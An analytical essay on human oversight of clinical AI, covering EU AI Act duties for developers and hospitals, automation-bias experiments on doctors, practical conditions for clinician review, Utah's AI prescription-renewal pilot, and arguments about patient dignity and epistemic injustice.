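Most of these frameworks depend on a clinician who can tell when the software is wrong and step in. The EU's AI Act will oblige developers and hospitals to make that possible. For most clinical AI, however, the duties start only in August 2028, and EU legislators are considering a proposal that could replace them before then. In experiments, doctors keep following wrong advice from AI, even after training in its use. Hospitals that want their reviewers to catch mistakes will have to act before the law requires it.

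### What the AI Act requires of developers and hospitals

The Act splits responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, here the hospital. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both. Either way, the overseer must be able to understand the system, override it and stop it. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD*, a case study of software that reads prostate scans, gives confidence indicators and pause or override controls as examples.

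Article 14 also wants overseers to remain aware of automation bias, though teaching doctors about it has achieved little so far.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026, *The EU AI Act*). A dermatologist who has passed the training course is competent, but lacks support if she has a full clinic every day. A hospital that breaches its duties for high-risk systems risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an EU-commissioned study that Dennstädt and colleagues cite, only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

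If the hospital in the invented skin-lesion example were in the EU, the AI provider would have to give the hospital's dermatologists a way to change a label before the result reached the patient. The hospital would have to choose which dermatologists oversee the system, train them and give them time to do it. Even if the provider does its part, oversight can still fail because nobody at the hospital has time to change the labels.

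These duties cover only high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, software counts as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that certifies products. Most diagnostic and decision support software needs this approval. The duties do not cover some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) explains that Annex III of the Act also classes certain sensitive uses as high-risk, which in health care include software that assesses emergency calls or prioritises ambulance dispatch.

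### The new dates and the device-law proposal

In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk AI, including those in Articles 14 and 26. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) gives the new dates, set by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027. Compliance guides written before July, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give August 2026.

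Some products will be exempt for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before that system's compliance date, it may keep selling the same type and model without new obligations until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could buy an established skin-lesion program in 2029 that was not designed to meet Article 14. The hospital would be wise to write the controls it needs into the purchase contract. Until the compliance dates, hospitals have a weaker duty under Article 4 to support their staff's AI literacy, and the amended text explicitly does not require anyone to reach a particular level of literacy.

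The duties may also change before they apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), known as COM(2025) 1023, would make the EU's two regulations on medical devices and diagnostic tests the main rules for medical AI by moving them from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Products under Section A laws must meet the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply directly to products under Section B laws, and the sector's own law has to supply the rest.

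The July amendment has already moved machinery to Section B. Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission must now write the Act's substantive requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2) into machinery law. That section includes Article 14 but not Article 26. If medical devices followed the same model, developers would still have to make oversight possible, but the hospital's duty to assign trained people with authority might have no replacement.

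Current device law would not fill this gap. The prostate case study finds no specific requirement for human oversight in that law, only a general call for safety mechanisms that might imply an override.

The industry argues that the move would avoid duplication. MedTech Europe's *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* gives the example of a company that makes AI software for detecting cancer in tissue samples. Device law already requires the company to show that the software is clinically valid and to monitor its safety after sale, so a separate procedure for the AI would repeat the work without adding a check that helps patients. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) opposed the same move when members of the European Parliament tried to put it into the July amendment, warning that medical AI would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties that go with it.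 MedTech Europe has a fair point about testing the product twice. But its examples concern what manufacturers must prove, so they don't show that requiring hospitals to give dermatologists time to check the software would duplicate anything.

The July amendment left medical devices in Section A. Khan and Saeed note that, as a compromise, the Commission may limit particular AI Act requirements where a sector's law protects people equally well. The Commission would struggle to use this power to limit the human oversight requirement, because device law has no equivalent.

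The December 2025 proposal has reopened the question, and at the end of 2026 it was well advanced but not law. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's text, and Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports that the full Parliament would vote in December. National health ministers agreed their position on 8 December, according to Sigmalive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026). Parliament and the ministers must still agree on a common text. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing and certification companies and so has a financial interest in the rules, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026) against taking devices out of the AI Act. It responded to the ministers' agreement in *Medizinprodukte*, objecting that their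 position would lower the safety requirements for AI.

### Other regulators, and the missing patient

American law treats a clinician's ability to check software as a reason to regulate it less. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support for health professionals does not count as a medical device if the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and need not rely mainly on the software. Programs that analyse medical images do not qualify, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would still regulate the skin-lesion software. Because the FDA regulates products rather than medical practice, it can ask a manufacturer how doctors will use the output but cannot order a hospital to give them an extra hour to check it.

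The World Health Organization and the World Medical Association can only make recommendations. In its 2021 guidance on AI for health, the WHO recommended that humans remain in control of medical decisions. The World Medical Association, a federation of national doctors' organisations, recommended in an October 2025 statement that a physician stay in the loop and have the final say over clinical decisions.

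None of these duties makes the patient an overseer. In Articles 14 and 26 she appears only as someone whose health and rights oversight should protect. The hospital must assign oversight to people with training and authority, and she has neither, even if she is the only person who looks at her mole again after the software clears it. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation from the hospital, but no part in its oversight. The WHO guidance comes closest to including patients. Under what it calls "human warranty", patients and clinicians both evaluate AI as organisations develop and deploy it. This gives patients a say over the system, but not over the decision about their own mole.

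### What doctors do with wrong advice

To test whether clinicians can do the job that these texts give them, researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice. In a 2023 study, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced readers were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and less than 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%. In another 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI cut their accuracy by about 11 percentage points from a baseline of 73%, and showing them which parts of an X-ray had driven the prediction did not significantly help.

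Newer experiments test whether training or more time would fix this. In 2025 Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken about 20 hours of AI literacy training. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. One group saw only correct recommendations, while the other saw planted errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning and the second 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial shows that substantial automation bias remained after the training, but without an untrained group it can't show whether the training reduced it.

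To study the effect of time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases they dropped a correct judgment because of wrong advice. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

The 7% is much smaller than the drop among Dratsch's radiologists, perhaps partly because Rosbach's pathologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. But doing so made no difference in the trial that Neely describes, so it may not be an easy remedy.

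All these doctors were working on test cases, with no patient present and no liability. They also saw wrong advice far more often than they would in a clinic. Half of the cases in one arm of Qazi's trial contained an error. At the invented hospital, the software clears 8,840 patients and misses 20 cancers, so a dermatologist checking the cleared photographs would come across one missed cancer in every 442 patients, on average. It is hard to stay suspicious for that long, so the experiments may well understate the problem.

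### Knowledge of the system

Van de Sande and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight: knowledge, time, authority and a practical means to intervene. According to Duke Health, they want organisations to provide for all four from when they buy a system until they retire it.

A dermatologist needs to know on whom the developer tested the program, which cancers it tends to miss and what information it lacks, such as whether the mole has changed. General lessons about AI are the easiest to provide but probably the least useful. According to the prostate case study, overseers must understand the clinical pathway as well as the software, since otherwise they cannot tell when an output makes no sense for the patient. In *Challenges and Limitations of Human Oversight in Ethical Artificial Intelligence Implementation*, van Voorst drew on roundtables with 121 clinicians and 35 ethicists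 and engineers, and found that oversight gets worse when clinicians lack digital literacy.

The hospital can run the program on its own past cases, because image-reading software often loses accuracy with new cameras or patients. It can then show its dermatologists the photographs that the program got wrong. Another program's mistakes would be less useful, because seeing a system fail helps clinicians mainly with similar recommendations. If ten dermatologists each spend half a day on this every year, the hospital loses about 40 hours of clinic time a year and also has to pay for the test on past cases.

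Such knowledge also goes out of date. Khan and Saeed point out that when a medical product runs on another company's general-purpose model, that company may retrain the model and change how the product behaves. They recommend that hospitals demand the model's documentation at purchase. Hospitals should also demand notice of changes.

A manager can find out whether reviewers know the software's weaknesses by asking them which patients it does worst on, or by checking the records for how often they overrule it. If the software does worse on dark skin but dermatologists overrule it no more often for patients with dark skin than for others, they either do not know about the weakness or are not using what they know.

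### Time to check the outputs

Suppose the invented hospital wants a dermatologist to read all 10,000 photographs and allows three minutes for each. The reading takes 500 hours, close to a third of a specialist's working year. A dermatologist who catches half of the 20 cancers that the software missed will find 10, or one for every 50 hours of reading. A dermatologist who mostly defers to the software and catches a tenth of them will find 2, or one for every 250 hours.

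The hospital pays the same for both reviewers, and either would leave the same record of 10,000 photographs, each approved by a dermatologist. Someone checking the rota or the audit trail could confirm that the hospital provided the time, but not that the time did any good. If the reviewer is the second kind, the same 500 hours might help patients more as 2,000 fifteen-minute appointments.

A hospital can find out which kind of reviewer it has by mixing old photographs with known diagnoses into the queue. If it adds photographs of 40 cancers that the software wrongly cleared, the better reviewer will catch about 20 and the worse one about 4. Reading the test photographs takes two hours a year. The hospital must keep them separate from live records so that no patient receives someone else's result. It should also tell the dermatologists about the tests, because they will then resent them less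 and may stay alert.

A shortage of time is easier to detect, because the software's logs can show how long each photograph stayed open. If the median is eight seconds, or falls by half towards the end of each session, clinicians are not getting the three minutes that were budgeted.

### Authority to disagree

A dermatologist may see the error and still accept the output because disagreeing takes more paperwork than agreeing, as Toro-Tobon and colleagues' thyroid example showed. The hospital can reduce that imbalance by asking for one line of reasoning whether the clinician accepts or overrules the output. It can also state in writing that her judgment stands without a manager's approval, and that the hospital will defend her if she disagrees on reasonable grounds and turns out to be wrong.

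*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends specifying who reviews a decision, when they review it, what information and power to reverse it they have, and how they record the review. *Beyond Automation* adds escalation pathways, so that a clinician with doubts knows whom to call. This matters most to junior staff, who may have the authority to overrule the software but be unwilling to do it alone.

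Giving clinicians real authority to overrule the software creates more work for the hospital, because they will use it. If the dermatologists overturned 10% of the software's 8,840 clearances, the hospital would have to find 884 more appointments a year. Second readers at the two NHS trusts in NICE's review overturned at least 40%. A manager who bought the software to shorten the queue has good reason to see such reviewers as a problem.

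An override rate near zero suggests that clinicians lack the authority to override the software, or have stopped checking its output. But a high rate does not prove that oversight works, since clinicians may be overriding the software at random. The hospital has to check what happened to the patients, including whether clinicians found any cancers by overriding the software.

### A practical means to intervene

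To intervene in one case, the dermatologist needs a control that works before the result takes effect. If the software sends letters automatically at noon and she reads the photographs at four, she is too late to stop a wrong letter. In the prostate case study, the system sends scans with uncertain results to manual review. Users can override the results for other scans and pass them to a radiologist, for instance when the image is poor, and they record their reasons.

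Someone must also be able to stop the whole service, which requires another way to see the patients. The invented hospital handles about 192 photographs a week. If it turned the software off and saw each patient for fifteen minutes instead, it would immediately need 48 hours of dermatologists' time every week. A hospital that has already reassigned those hours cannot realistically stop the service, even if its policy says it can, and it will be tempted to let a doubtful system run while it investigates. Keeping some spare capacity, or an agreement with a neighbouring hospital, uses up part of the savings that justified buying the software.

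The simplest test is a drill in which the hospital switches the system off for a day. A hospital that has never done this does not know whether it can. Other signs of trouble are corrections dated after the patient's letter, and staff who phone the software company to find out how to reverse a result.

### Oversight after launch

Hospitals may make these efforts at the start and then let them lapse. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to continue overseeing the system once it was in use. Yesil goes too far in concluding that oversight vanishes when the software goes live, because 12 studies are not many and a study can leave out a monitoring committee that exists. Still, it is telling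 that the researchers described their doctors' role before launch but not after. The review includes a six-point checklist that runs from design to maintenance.

Continuing to audit only a small sample of cases takes little work, but it can easily miss a decline in the software's accuracy. If the invented hospital rechecked a random 5% of its cleared patients each year, it would read 442 photographs in about 22 hours. On average the sample would contain one of the 20 missed cancers, and there is a 36% chance that it would contain none. Even if the software's misses doubled to 40, the sample would contain only two on average, and the hospital could not tell that increase from chance. It would be more likely to notice a decline if it matched its discharged patients against later cancer diagnoses and made it easy for patients to report a mole that keeps changing.

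### The BMJ and Lancet critiques

In 2026 two leading medical journals published attacks on the whole approach. Toro-Tobon and colleagues, in the BMJ, argue that putting a clinician "in the loop" moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already have little time or attention to spare. They also object that the phrase covers very different products. An emergency department's risk score is often built in-house and unregulated, a radiology program is a regulated device, and the generative AI in a GP's surgery is often a general-purpose product that no medical regulator has examined. Only the radiology program reliably has a manufacturer that regulators can require to build in the means of oversight, so clinicians using the other two may not have those means.

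The *Lancet* viewpoint by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues describes human oversight as mostly symbolic, according to the summary reproduced by Pakenham-Walsh (2026) in *The Lancet*. Time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints reduce oversight to quick approvals. In poorer countries, where clinicians have enormous patient loads, a rule that assumes somebody is always free to check may even increase the risk. Abulibdeh and colleagues also think that a single reviewer, however diligent, is badly placed to see harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups.

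Suppose that each year 200 of the invented hospital's patients are older women with dark skin, and that 4 of them have cancer. Software that worked as well for them as for everyone else would miss one of their cancers every two or three years. If it found only half, it would miss two a year. With those two cases spread over ten dermatologists, none of them would notice a pattern. More time per photograph would not help, because only someone who pooled the results over several years and broke them down by group could discover it.

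The viewpoint proposes that clinicians treat AI as one voice in their deliberation, that communities own part of the governance, and that legal liability move from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools. Moving liability would give hospitals a financial reason to provide the conditions that van de Sande and colleagues list. Others want to rely less on clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that the law professor W. Nicholson Price II thinks current oversight depends too heavily on individual clinicians reviewing each recommendation. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points to complex reasoning tasks on which AI alone outperforms humans with access to the same AI.

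Those who defend human oversight have two replies. Parsons and Rodman would say that a patient needs someone to answer for her treatment, even if the software is the better diagnostician. This is a reason to have a responsible doctor, but not to have that doctor approve 10,000 photographs. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that a clinician's presence is not enough, but blame the lack of conditions that hospitals can supply. They may be right, but their paper is a commentary, not a trial, and the physicians in Qazi's study had training and still followed bad advice. A hospital that acts on their argument must provide the 500 hours and the spare capacity, and then measure whether its reviewers catch anything. A hospital unwilling to do this would be more honest if it told patients that the software decides.

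### Utah: renewals without a clinician's review

Utah has tried letting an AI renew existing prescriptions without a clinician approving each one. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot with the company Doctronic for people with chronic conditions, and officials waived rules that would have prevented it. The AI asks patients about their condition and medicines and, if it finds no problem, sends the renewal to a pharmacy. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes painkillers, ADHD medicines and injections. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs. After that, the AI can issue renewals in that class on its own, though it is supposed to pass uncertain cases to a doctor.

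The pilot therefore concentrates human review at the start, when people are most likely to be paying attention. But 250 cases can rule out only fairly common errors. If the physicians found no serious mistake in any of the 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the number of cases). Over 10,000 renewals, that would be 120 serious mistakes. The real rate may be far lower, but the state would need about 3,000 cases without a serious mistake to show that it was below one in a thousand.

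Renewing a blood pressure tablet that someone has taken for years is also easier than judging a new mole, and a patient who runs out of tablets because no doctor was free comes to harm too. The pharmacist and the patient can still catch a mistake before the patient takes the drug. The pharmacist has training and a professional duty to query a dangerous prescription, and the patient may be the only one who knows that another doctor stopped the tablets last month.

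## Whether institutional conditions protect patients' dignity

Some ethicists think that a clinician who lacks the time, training and authority to overrule software cannot treat patients with dignity. The usual reason for a hospital to spend money on these things is to catch errors, but the ethicists' reason would hold even if clinicians caught very few.

### The argument in four steps

Set out in full, the argument runs as follows.

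1. Respecting a patient's dignity includes answering her as a person who can give and receive reasons.
2. Only someone who can take responsibility for a decision can answer her about it, so such a person must stand behind the decision.
3. That person can answer her only if the institution supplies knowledge of the system, time, authority to disagree and a practical means to intervene.
4. So the institution protects patients' dignity by supplying them.

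The first step comes from Kant, by way of O'Neill and of Salloch and Eriksen. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues defend the second in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026), arguing that software cannot bear responsibility. The four conditions in the third step come from van de Sande and colleagues, who proposed them for effective oversight. Connecting them to a patient's claim to reasons is a reconstruction. The conclusion in this bare form is also a reconstruction, though Omeljančiuk and colleagues come close to it when they describe "meaningful human control" as the institutional precondition that safeguards patients' dignity and clinicians' autonomy. The phrase means that people have enough real influence over an automated system to remain responsible for what it does.

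The conclusion is too strong even if the first three steps are true. In that case, a hospital that withholds time or authority stops its clinicians from answering patients properly, but clinicians who have both may still not use them to answer anyone.

The appeal to reasons also leaves out some patients. A nurse who mocks a man with advanced dementia violates his dignity, even though he could not follow an explanation of his treatment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues can account for this because they also draw on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that another person's suffering by itself obliges us to respond. Van Kolfschooten likewise thinks that patients' rights deserve special protection because people who need care are vulnerable and dependent. Giving patients reasons is therefore only one part of respecting their dignity, and for the man with dementia, gentle staff matter more than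 a dermatologist's authority to override a label.

Catholic teaching avoids this difficulty by grounding dignity in a person's creation by God rather than in the ability to reason. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. In October he told AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight, and that granting AI systems legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic World News, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*). He thinks many of the right principles are already known but the world lacks institutions to apply them. The Church runs thousands of hospitals, so his view may influence how some of them use AI. But he was speaking about AI in general, and people who don't share his theology will need other reasons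 to agree.

### Must a person stand behind the decision?

Omeljančiuk and colleagues take their main argument from the physician Edmund Pellegrino and the philosopher David Thomasma, who held that medicine has an "internal morality" because it exists for the good of sick people. Illness takes away some of a person's freedom and forces her to trust somebody. A doctor who enters the profession publicly promises to use her skills for patients' good. Pellegrino called this promise the "act of profession", and Omeljančiuk and colleagues think no AI system can make it.

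Pellegrino holds that a clinician must work out what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. Software helps with the first two questions, but the third depends on the patient's values and circumstances, which are often missing from the data. *Automation complacency* (Janhonen, Saadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an algorithm that finds a patient who cannot walk on level ground safe to go home and have physiotherapy there. His building has stairs at the entrance and more stairs up to his bedroom, which a nurse would quickly learn by asking him about his home.

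Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a clinician is responsible for justifying the use of general knowledge in an individual case, responding to the patient's suffering, and judging what is right for that case. They think AI can do none of these because it lacks consciousness and moral sensitivity. That claim is contested, but the case for human responsibility doesn't depend on it. A language model can already produce fluent reasons for a discharge, but it can't lose a licence or owe the patient an apology, so somebody else has to answer for the result.

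This doesn't show that a clinician must consider each patient, and neither does Parsons and Rodman's case for a doctor who answers for treatment. In the invented skin-lesion hospital, a named dermatologist could answer for the policy of letting software clear low-risk lesions, and take calls from patients who wanted to discuss theirs. Omeljančiuk and colleagues would probably find this inadequate. They read the AI Act as concerned with whether a system is safe to operate, whereas meaningful human control concerns whether its use is appropriate for this patient. They think only a meeting between clinician and patient can settle that second question. Fifteen-minute meetings with the 8,840 patients whom the software clears would take 2,210 hours a year, more than one dermatologist's full working time. Omeljančiuk and colleagues don't take that time into account.

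Janhonen and colleagues offer a more practical test, which is whether a clinician could check a recommendation in the time a clinic allows. Some products sold as decision support are too complex for any clinician to do this, and they call the result "decision substitution". A signature on such a recommendation does not mean that anyone vouches for it.

### What the internal-morality account asks of hospitals

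Omeljančiuk and colleagues derive five requirements from their account:

- Clinical judgement takes priority over the software's output.
- Nobody forces clinicians to follow the output, including by making disagreement slower than agreement.
- Clinicians can trace and understand outputs well enough to see where they don't fit a patient.
- Patients know when AI contributes to their care, and know its purpose, benefits, risks and limits.
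- Clinicians choose which of the available tools to use in a given case.

They divide responsibility for these requirements among hospital boards, professional societies, licensing authorities and individual departments. A hospital board, for instance, must not adopt policies that compel staff to follow a system, while a department must arrange its workflow so that clinicians have time to think. When a requirement conflicts with efficiency, they hold that the requirement takes priority if the clinician could otherwise no longer act as a moral agent towards the patient.

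These requirements demand more than a button for overriding the software. They also address errors that clinicians can make when they agree with the software. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which a clinician reaches a wrong conclusion, the AI makes the same mistake, and the clinician takes the agreement as proof. This happened in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system were, and explanations of the AI's reasoning did little to reduce it.

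However, four of the five requirements protect the clinician's position, and only the one about telling patients concerns patients directly. The last requirement limits what patients can ask for, because Omeljančiuk and colleagues don't think that consent to treatment should let a patient restrict the doctor's choice of diagnostic tools. The account relies on clinicians to use their freedom for the patient's good. Most probably will, but it offers little to a patient whose doctor does not believe her.

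### The opioid-risk score

In the United States, a program called NarxCare scores patients on their risk of misusing opioids, and doctors and pharmacists can see the score with the patient's records. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) uses NarxCare to show how software can damage a patient's standing. The public does not know everything that goes into the score. According to the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, whose work the paper cites, the inputs include criminal records, past sexual assault, and how far the patient has travelled to a doctor or pharmacy.

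Some of these inputs have innocent explanations. People in rural areas travel a long way for any kind of care, and people with complicated illnesses see many doctors. In one study, 20% of the patients flagged for apparently shopping around for doctors and pharmacies had cancer.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio retell the case of a woman with endometriosis, a painful disease of the tissue around the womb. A hospital discharged her because of a high score, without letting her explain why she might need strong painkillers. It later turned out that her record included her pet's medicines, which had contributed to the score. She could have explained this if anyone had asked.

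She experienced what Fricker calls testimonial injustice, a form of epistemic injustice. It occurs when prejudice leads a listener to give someone less credibility than she deserves, as when a doctor discounts a woman's pain because he believes women exaggerate. Fricker also describes hermeneutical injustice, in which people cannot make sense of an experience, or communicate it, because their society lacks the concepts. Women with postpartum depression suffered this before medicine recognised the condition.

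Pozzi (2024), in *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare*, extends Fricker's idea to software. A doctor with no prejudice against a patient's sex or race may still, by default, believe a risk score over what she tells him. Pozzi thinks this can wrong the patient even if the score is accurate in her case, because the doctor has used the score in place of his own judgement of whether she is credible.

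Doctors have to weigh evidence, and people who misuse opioids sometimes lie about it, so a good score would justify some doubt, though less than doctors may think. In a hypothetical clinic, 1,000 patients ask for painkillers and 50 of them misuse opioids. A score with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% flags 40 of those 50 and also 190 of the other 950, so more than four in five of the flagged patients do not misuse opioids. The flag is a reason to ask a patient more questions, but a doctor who stops listening because of it treats the patient unjustly and will usually be mistaken.

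Doctors in this position are not free to judge for themselves either. Oliva points out that a doctor who prescribes opioids to a patient with a high score risks legal liability and even the loss of her licence. In one study, clinicians said they declined to prescribe to new patients with worrying prescription profiles unless the condition was acute and they could verify it. Other research found that clinicians often broke off communication with such patients or didn't tell them what the profile showed.

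The case therefore supports the claim that clinicians need authority to disagree, because a doctor who fears losing her licence can hardly weigh what a patient tells her. It also shows that authority is not enough, because a doctor who thinks most pain patients lie could go on believing the score even if legislators removed the legal threat and she had ample time and training.

### Epistemic justice as a condition of control

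Pozzi and Santoni de Sio conclude that people do not have meaningful control over medical AI unless patients get a fair hearing. They rely on an account of control that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven, which has two requirements. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved to understand what the system can do and recognise their moral responsibility for it. "Tracking" requires the whole arrangement of software, staff and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people.

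Training dermatologists and giving them authority mostly helps with tracing. Tracking also depends on patients, because no arrangement can respond to reasons that never reach it. In the endometriosis case, the hospital's decision was missing a fact the patient could have supplied (the pet's medicines), and the arrangement failed because nobody asked her. On this account, ignoring her was a failure of control as well as an insult.

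Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three ways patients' reasons get lost. Staff may treat a patient purely as a source of data, using her scans and prescription history but not her account of her illness. A patient whom doctors have repeatedly disbelieved may lose confidence in her ability to explain. Or she may be able to explain but hold back because she expects nobody will take her seriously. The philosopher Kristie Dotson calls this last case "testimonial smothering".

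Smothering is hard to detect because the consultation seems to go well. The patient answers yes or no, accepts the decision and doesn't complain. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio have no direct evidence of how often NarxCare causes smothering, and they infer it from research on how patients and doctors communicate. The inference is plausible, but a study that asked patients with high scores what they had left out would be useful.

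Their account also doesn't settle whose reasons are relevant, or how much a patient's word should count against other evidence. They chose pain management because only the patient can report her pain, and they accept that her testimony may matter less in radiology. Skin lesions fall between the two, since a patient cannot see whether the cells are malignant but can report changes that a single photograph doesn't show.

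Pozzi and Santoni de Sio also do not think hospitals can solve the problem just by inviting patients to take part, because designers may collect patients' views and keep only what fits their own idea of the problem. They mostly propose large remedies, such as long-term public research programmes and limits on the power of technology companies. A hospital could start smaller by showing patients the score, letting them correct the data behind it, and promising to defend doctors who record a good reason for departing from the score.

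### The case against

Too little automation can injure patients' dignity. A woman who waits four months to hear whether her mole is cancer may feel that the hospital has forgotten her, and if a tired dermatologist then misses a melanoma, a courteous explanation will not make up for it. Janhonen and colleagues worry about automation but accept that it could guarantee everyone a minimum and uniform level of consideration. Unlike a clinician, a program doesn't neglect patients because of a bad day or a lapse in attention.

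Care can also degrade patients when no software is involved. *The experiences of psychiatric patients, their caregivers and companions* found that psychiatric inpatients lost dignity when staff left them out of decisions about their treatment. In *Dignity Violations and Barriers to Dignity Assurance for Terminally Ill Patients*, health professionals described six kinds of violation, including humiliation, inattentiveness and manipulation, but said violations were fairly rare. A participant in the interview study *Ethical use of artificial intelligence to prevent sudden cardiac death* half-joked that he might soon prefer an hour with a computer to an appointment with his doctor.

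These objections show that a human presence is not enough to protect dignity. They are weaker against the claim that institutions must supply the right conditions, because bad conditions cause much of the bad care. The cardiac patients mainly blamed their doctors' workload, and they feared that AI would make care even more impersonal. In *Nurses' perception of threats to human dignity in caring for patients*, nurses who had cared for people with COVID-19 attributed the threats partly to organisational factors and partly to how staff behaved. A hospital can improve the organisation by giving staff more time, but it needs other measures, such as training, supervision or discipline, to change how they behave.

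The objection about waiting is harder to answer. Time that a dermatologist spends explaining decisions is time away from other patients. If software lets a hospital see everybody within two weeks, while a personal answer from a dermatologist for each patient would stretch the wait to three months, many patients would reasonably choose the software. A defender of dignity can insist that somebody be available to answer patients who ask, but would find it much harder to justify making everyone wait for an answer that most of them don't want.

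In *Dignity is a useless concept*, a 2003 BMJ editorial, the bioethicist Ruth Macklin argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics add nothing to respect for persons or their autonomy. If she is right, a hospital that obtains proper consent has no further duty to protect patients' dignity.

In the opioid case, a doctor can refuse to prescribe without violating the patient's autonomy, because no patient is entitled to opioids on demand. But she still wrongs a truthful patient if she refuses to hear him. Macklin could reasonably reply that respect for persons already covers this. The case still shows that the hospital has duties beyond obtaining consent, whatever we call them. Macklin's criticism is useful to anyone who writes hospital policy, because a promise to "respect dignity" is nearly impossible to verify. It is fairly easy to verify a promise that a clinician will listen to a patient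 who disputes a score and check what he says.

### Do people feel degraded by AI decisions?

*Medical AI and human dignity* (Formosa, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) reports the most direct experiment. In it, 478 people in North America imagined being patients in two or three short scenarios each. Either a healthcare professional or an AI app decided whether they had an anxiety disorder, an eye disease or skin cancer, or whether they would get a kidney or a ventilator. Participants then rated, from 1 to 5, how far the decision-maker had treated them like an object and how far with dignity and respect.

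| Decision | Felt dehumanised by human | Felt dehumanised by AI | Felt respected by human | Felt respected by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis given | 2.50 | 3.17 | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| No diagnosis given | 2.78 | 3.26 | 3.55 | 3.14 |
| Kidney or ventilator given | 2.62 | 3.31 | 3.55 | 3.37 |
| Kidney or ventilator withheld | 3.01 | 3.52 | 3.06 | 2.80 |

Participants found the AI more dehumanising in every row, including when it gave them what they needed. The gap ranged from about 0.5 to 0.7 points. The AI's scores were only a little above the middle of the scale, so on average they did not find its decisions deeply degrading.

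How respected people felt followed a different pattern. For diagnoses, people felt more respected by a human than by an AI, and the outcome made no significant difference. For kidneys and ventilators, people who received one felt about half a point more respected than those who did not, and whether a human or an AI decided made no statistically significant difference. One participant wrote, "I felt treated with dignity and respect because I got a good result."

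That remark shows how hard it is to measure dignity by asking people about it. A fair process treats patients with equal respect whether or not they get the kidney, but those who don't are likely to report less respect. In the diagnostic scenarios, Formosa and colleagues counted a diagnosis as the good outcome because it explained the patient's symptoms, but many people would think it better to hear that their mole is not cancer.

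The experiment compared a human deciding alone with an AI deciding alone. In Macquarie University's *How can humans keep their dignity, when handing decisions over to AI?*, Formosa says that people generally prefer AI that assists a clinician, but none of the scenarios included that arrangement. The scenarios also didn't vary whether the clinician had time, knowledge or authority. The experiment therefore can't show whether institutional conditions protect dignity, even if dignity is judged only by how people feel. Researchers could test this by showing people recorded consultations in which a doctor uses the same AI result with and without the time and freedom to discuss it.

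### What patients and experts say

Alves, Alhussein and colleagues (2025), in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Trustworthy AI for Parkinson Disease Management*, held online workshops with 11 people who have Parkinson's disease and 6 health professionals. The patients strongly preferred AI supervised by a professional. One said it was good to know that "you're not being treated only by a machine". But the same person expected AI to make diagnosis fairer, saying that an algorithm works equally for everybody and "There is no prejudice."

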